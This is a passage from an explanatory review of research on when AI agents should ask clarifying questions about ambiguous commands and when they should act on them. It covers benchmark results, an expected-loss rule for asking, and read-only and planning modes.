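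The 85.3% is probably somewhat inflated. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests and used GPT-5.1-Codex to check whether the rewrites were clear enough. A rewrite passed automatically if GPT-5.1-Codex solved the task from it, which favoured that model in the later test. The rewriting also drew on code known to be correct, so the clarified requests may have included hints about method as well as the user's meaning. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap, because models from other companies also improved a lot.

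The more serious limitation for logical metonymy is the kind of ambiguity in the requests. Xu and colleagues sort the ambiguities into seven types in three groups. About 17% of the cases concern which data the user means, such as whether "sales" means money or the number of items sold. About 35% concern undefined ideas, such as how recent a "recent" record must be. The remaining 48.5% or so concern rules that are incomplete, contradictory or unclear at their limits.

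None of PrepBench's seven types is a missing action. The type called "operation incomplete" refers to a rule that doesn't cover every case. In the example, fragile items cost $5 to ship and orders of $100 or more cost $3, which leaves the fee for a sturdy $40 item unstated. The action, calculating a fee, is clear, and only the amount is missing. PrepBench therefore provides good evidence that unstated details lead agents to wrong results, but no direct evidence about commands such as "finish the dataset", which don't specify whether to label, clean or combine the records.

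A smaller experiment in the same work bears on whether users would notice a wrong choice. Sixteen people with experience of data preparation each judged whether six attempts at a task were correct, three shown as code and three as a diagram of the steps. They were right 73% of the time with code and 85% with diagrams, but the difference is only six judgements out of 48, so the advantage of diagrams is uncertain. Even these experienced users misjudged about a quarter of the attempts shown as code, which suggests that users won't reliably catch an agent's mistaken guess.

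### Wording and the difficulty of software issues

A much larger study found that wording had little to do with whether a coding agent succeeded. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 tasks in which an agent had to fix a reported problem in a program. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B and attempted most tasks several times. An attempt counted as a success if the changed program passed all its tests.

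Al-Haque and Johnson measured 54 features of each task and used them to predict whether the agent would succeed at least once. Thirteen features described the correct solution (for example, how many separate places in the code it changed), 14 described the project (for example, how many files it had), and 27 described the wording of the request. They judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved task gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

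The wording features alone reached an AUC of only 0.599. The solution and project features together reached 0.861, and adding the wording features raised this to 0.863. Problems that required scattered changes in large projects were hard even when the description was clear.

Wording seemed to matter more for tasks of middling difficulty. In 70% of the 575 tasks with a predicted chance of success close to the average, at least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks. Even 70% is less than chance would produce, because half of all the features described wording, so five picked at random would include at least one wording feature about 97% of the time. In the middling tasks, the strongest wording feature typically had about 40% as much influence as the strongest feature of the code.

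The study doesn't show that missing actions are harmless, because its features couldn't detect them. The features included long sentences, chains of "and", and pronouns that could refer to more than one noun. "Finish the migration" has three words, no "and" and no pronoun, so it would look clear by these measures. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge a related limitation, that their features can't distinguish sentences that people interpret differently from those that only have a complicated structure. Every task also required the same action, which was to change the code until the tests passed.

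Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the same half-written migration and test database each time and changing only the instruction, to "finish the migration", "finish writing the migration" or "finish running the migration". They could then repeat the test with a complete but unapplied file. If the agent, told only to "finish the migration", wrote the rest of the half-written file but ran the complete one, it would be using the state of the system. If it did the same thing in both cases, it would be relying on a fixed preference. Adding a message that the developer is waiting for approval would show whether the agent can also recognise when the state of the system suggests the wrong action.

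## When an agent should ask which action is meant, 2025 to 2026

An agent told to "finish the migration" can run the migration, since that is the most likely meaning, or ask the developer what is left to do. It is usually best to start with a step that is harmless on every reading, such as listing the migrations already applied to the database. If two readings are still possible after that, the agent has to decide whether asking is worth interrupting the developer.

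### A rule for asking or acting

Let p be the probability that the agent's chosen reading is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question, with L and c both in minutes of the user's time. Acting without asking loses (1 − p) × L on average. Asking costs c and nothing more, provided the answer settles the matter. Asking therefore pays when

(1 − p) × L > c

The agent should act without asking only if p is at least 1 − c/L. Scale Labs, a research group that tests agents on tasks with missing information, also considers both the value of the information and the burden of getting it.

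The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on the assumption that a question takes up 1.5 minutes of the user's time, including the time to get back to other work.

| Command and chosen reading | p | L | Average loss from acting | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| "Finish the report": write, before opening the file | 60% | 5 min | 2 min | ask |
| "Finish the report": check, after opening the file | 73% | 5 min | 1.35 min | act |
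| "Finish the migration": run it on the live database | 95% | 480 min | 24 min | ask |

The first two rows reuse the probabilities from the earlier example, a report whose figures were corrected only in the first half. A user can undo a wrong guess about the report in five minutes, so the agent may act once p reaches 70%. Opening the file barely inconveniences the user, and here it makes the question unnecessary.

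The migration in the third row deletes a column that nobody has backed up, and collecting the data again would take people eight hours. The agent would have to be 99.7% sure before running it. It should therefore ask about the migration and not the report, even though it is more confident about the migration.

Acting on a less likely reading is sometimes better. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the developer wants the agent to run the migration and a 30% chance that they only want a last check. Running it by mistake wastes 480 minutes, while only checking it by mistake wastes the minute the developer needs to type "now run it". On average, running wastes 144 minutes and checking wastes 0.7. The agent should check the file and report back, which wastes less time on average than asking.

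### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that when an agent is 95% sure, it is right about 95% of the time. If the agent is 99.9% sure that the migration is meant but is right only 95% of the time, it will go ahead because it expects to lose half a minute on average, while the true average loss is 24 minutes. An agent that never considers a second reading, like many human readers, in effect sets p at 100% and never asks.

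One way to estimate p is to ask the model for it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a web agent to score its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and to give its confidence in its next action separately. The prompts also tell the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind. These scores may not be calibrated, so someone still has to compare them with how often the model was right.

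Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, likewise separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Asking the user a question mainly reduces the first kind, so an agent that doesn't know how to write a migration gains little by asking whether to write it. Their method works on the parameters of an agent's tools, such as a date or a file name.

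The rule also assumes that the answer settles the matter. A user who replies "just get it finished" has spent the 1.5 minutes and told the agent nothing. If an answer settles the matter with probability q, and the agent otherwise acts on its first guess, asking pays when

q × (1 − p) × L > c

When q is one half, the question about the unopened report is no longer worth asking, because it takes 1.5 minutes and saves only 1. The question about the migration is still worth asking, because it saves 12 minutes. An agent can raise q by naming the possible actions in its question. For example, "Should I write a conclusion or check the other four tables?" is easier to answer usefully than "What do you mean by finish?"

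### Coding agents with information missing

Most studies of clarifying questions remove details from a request but keep its action, so they are only indirect evidence about requests like "finish the report", which leaves the action unstated. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) comes closest to removing the action. It uses GPT-4o to write three vaguer versions of each of 750 short programming problems, 2,250 in all. One version omits the goal, another omits technical requirements such as the sort order, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. Some of the vague terms are verbs, such as "organize" and "clean up", which still name an action, but only loosely, as "clean the folder" does.

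When GPT-4o, now an old model, had to write code from the vague versions without asking questions, it solved 8.94% of the problems. With the missing information restored, it solved 89.02%. It did worst with vague terms (6.71%), followed by missing goals (9.76%) and missing requirements (10.37%). These results are thin evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that vague terms are the hardest problem. The three percentages match 11, 16 and 17 correct solutions out of 164, the size of HumanEval, one of their two sources of problems. If the results come from HumanEval, the worst and best of the three differ by six problems.

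Guessing is also less dangerous in ordinary work than the 80-point drop suggests. Li and colleagues removed information that the solution needed, and the model couldn't find it elsewhere, whereas an agent told to finish a report can open the report to work out what is meant.

Li and colleagues also tested 11 coding agents in scripted conversations. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one gap at a time. All the agents had instructions that encouraged questions, so the scores measure how well they ask but not whether they would notice the need to ask without encouragement.

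Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, solely to ask questions. They tested it on 250 reports of real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. GPT-5 had rewritten each report to omit details such as the error message, the expected behaviour or the software version. CLARITI asked its questions, a simulated user answered them from the full report, and a separate agent then tried to fix the program. That agent's task was always to fix the program, so the omitted details never included the action to take.

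| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Problems fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions; their scores of 36.8% and 35.6% differ by three problems. Many of the questions were still wasted, since only about 37% from either model were about information that was in the full report but missing from the shortened one. Real users may know more than they put in a report, so this percentage is at best a rough guide to q.

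Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded CLARITI during training for asking questions that users could answer. Without that reward, the share of problems it fixed fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by cluttering the agent's context, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano did better with the same 34%.

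In one of their examples, a user complained of unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked for the intermediate typesetting file and whether the spaces in it were typed characters or spacing that the typesetting program had added, which is harder to answer than CLARITI's request for screenshots. A question about a missing action should be easier to answer than most of the questions in their examples, because users generally know whether they want a report written or checked, unless they had no particular action in mind.

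Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, also used a version of SWE-bench Verified with context missing. They split the work between two agents, one to write the code and one to watch for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about this study and *ClarEval*, reports that the model solved 54.8% when it couldn't ask and just over 70% when it had the full description.

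The pair asked no questions on 31% of the tasks. According to Vaughan, an agent that couldn't ask questions solved 77.6% of those tasks but only 54.8% of all tasks, so the pair had mostly asked questions on the harder ones.

*CONTRA* (2026) is less favourable to this method and presents a rival that looks for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. In a comparison with four other models and at most five questions per task, the method from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions. The comparison comes from the rival method's own developers, but their criterion fits the ask-or-act rule. If every answer would lead the agent to write the same code, a wrong guess does no harm and the agent has no need to ask.

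### Phone agents that can't ask

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. In the paper's example, a user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The clearest instruction gives these choices and the steps in the app, and the next gives only the choices. The third says to order a Filet-O-Fish meal but leaves out details, and the vaguest says to order a hamburger meal without specifying which one. All four instructions state the action, ordering.

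The agents AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2, which could not ask the user questions, completed none of the tasks with the vaguest instructions. AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the tasks with the clearest. Fairy, which could ask questions, completed 26.2% of the tasks at the third level. When Sun and colleagues switched off its questions and repeated the tasks it had completed, it failed them all.

The test was partly designed to produce those zeros. Wherever an instruction left a choice open, Sun and colleagues had the simulated user want something other than the app's default, so that an agent couldn't succeed by accepting the default. This is a reasonable way to stop lucky guesses from counting as understanding, but many real users do want the default, so the zeros overstate how often a guess would fail in practice.

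Agents that could ask for missing information often didn't. On average, the better version of Fairy obtained about 18% of the missing information by asking questions, and another agent, UI-Tars, obtained 12%. An agent that can ask questions must therefore also recognise when an instruction is incomplete.

### The case against frequent questions

A question can delay a job by much longer than it takes to answer. If a user gives an agent a long job at six in the evening and goes home, a question at five past six may hold up the work until morning, unless the agent can get on with another part of the job. Frequent questions can also defeat the purpose of delegating, because a user who has to specify every step might as well do the work.

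The clearest evidence against asking more comes from *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a Microsoft study by Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026). They gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous factual questions, database queries and requests for charts. Each request left out a detail or the intended sense of a word, such as whether "senior" employees are the oldest, the highest-ranking or the longest-serving. The model either had no instructions about ambiguity or was told to ask whenever it detected any. A simulated user answered its questions and corrected its wrong guesses for up to ten turns. The last three columns give averages per conversation.

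| Task | Told to ask? | Correct in the end | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Turns |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual questions | no | 63.5% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Factual questions | yes | 59.8% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 |
| Database queries | no | 66.2% | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| Database queries | yes | 61.7% | 0.34 | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| Charts | no | 69.5% | 1.16 | 0.00 | 1.8 |
| Charts | yes | 70.1% | 0.73 | 0.08 | 2.3 |

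The instruction to ask reduced wrong assumptions by more than 60% for factual questions and database queries and by 37% for charts. But conversations became longer, accuracy fell by about four points in two of the three tests, and the model kept returning to matters the user had already settled. It sometimes asked the user to confirm a meaning it had inferred correctly.

Dutta and colleagues then wrote a more selective prompt, based on mistakes in 600 earlier conversations. It raised the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions from 32% to 39% for factual questions, from 36% to 45% for database queries and from 20% to 32% for charts. Accuracy changed little.

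These results apply mainly to commands that are easy to undo. The simulated user corrected each wrong guess in the next turn and the model tried again, so L was about one extra turn. An agent that has deleted a column can't try again, so for a command like that, avoiding most of the wrong assumptions would be worth several tedious questions.

On larger jobs, an agent may also fail to use the answers it gets. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GLM-5.1 build 50 small programs from descriptions that left out many details of what each program should do. With up to 8 questions per program, the agent's programs passed 22.9% of the tests. The pass rate was 37.4% with 16 questions and 34.4% with 24. That last drop is small and may be chance, but the extra questions clearly didn't help much, even though the agent uncovered more of the requirements. Giving the agent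 ready-made example tests to run raised the pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%.

Vaughan also argues from *Ask or Assume?* that more questions don't help. In the two-agent system, Kimi K2.6 averaged 8.7 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.1 on the tasks where they asked any, yet both solved 69.4% of the tasks. This is weak evidence, because Kimi K2.6 might have done worse with fewer questions.

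The objection to frequent questions is weaker when an instruction leaves out the action than when it leaves out details. A vague description of a program can leave 20 details open, and asking about all of them burdens the user. "Finish the report" usually leaves two or three plausible actions once the agent has looked at the file, and one question can settle which one the user wants.

### Read-only and planning modes

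A user can also rule out some readings before giving the command. For example, a read-only mode stops an agent from changing files. The agent then can't alter the database when told to "finish the migration" or overwrite an approved page when told to "finish the report", but it can still read, check and propose text.

A planning mode adds a description of what the agent intends to do. Vaughan describes the planning mode in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. In this mode, the agent gathers context and proposes a plan before it writes any code. Codex CLI also has a "suggest" mode, in which the user approves every step, and a "full-auto" mode for work that needs no interaction.

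These modes have an advantage over the ask-or-act rule because they don't depend on the agent's estimate of p. An agent that has never considered a second reading won't ask about it, but its plan may include the step "apply the migration to the live database", and a developer who is waiting for a colleague's approval can then stop the agent. The plan has to name the action, however, because the developer can't tell from "finish the migration" what the agent will do.

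Approval also takes the user's time on every task, including those where the agent would have been right. If reading a plan takes as long as answering a question, the user in the invented example spends 1.5 minutes per report to avoid losing an average of 1.35 minutes. In the migration example, the same 1.5 minutes avoids an average loss of 24 minutes. Users who have to approve dozens of harmless steps may also stop reading them and miss a harmful one.

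Vaughan recommends approval at every step when the work is often ambiguous. Vaughan also suggests a standing instruction that tells the agent not to guess, because guessing fails 91% of the time on ambiguous tasks. That figure is GPT-4o's result on programming problems with necessary information removed, and it doesn't apply to an agent that can see that Lena's report has two empty headings and that the conversation stopped just before them. An agent that followed the instruction too strictly would still ask her what she meant.

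The ask-or-act rule supports a narrower setting, in which the agent works freely on drafts and copies but needs approval for steps that are hard to undo. If told to "finish the migration", the agent could complete the file and try it on a test database. It would then stop and ask only whether to run the migration on the live database now.
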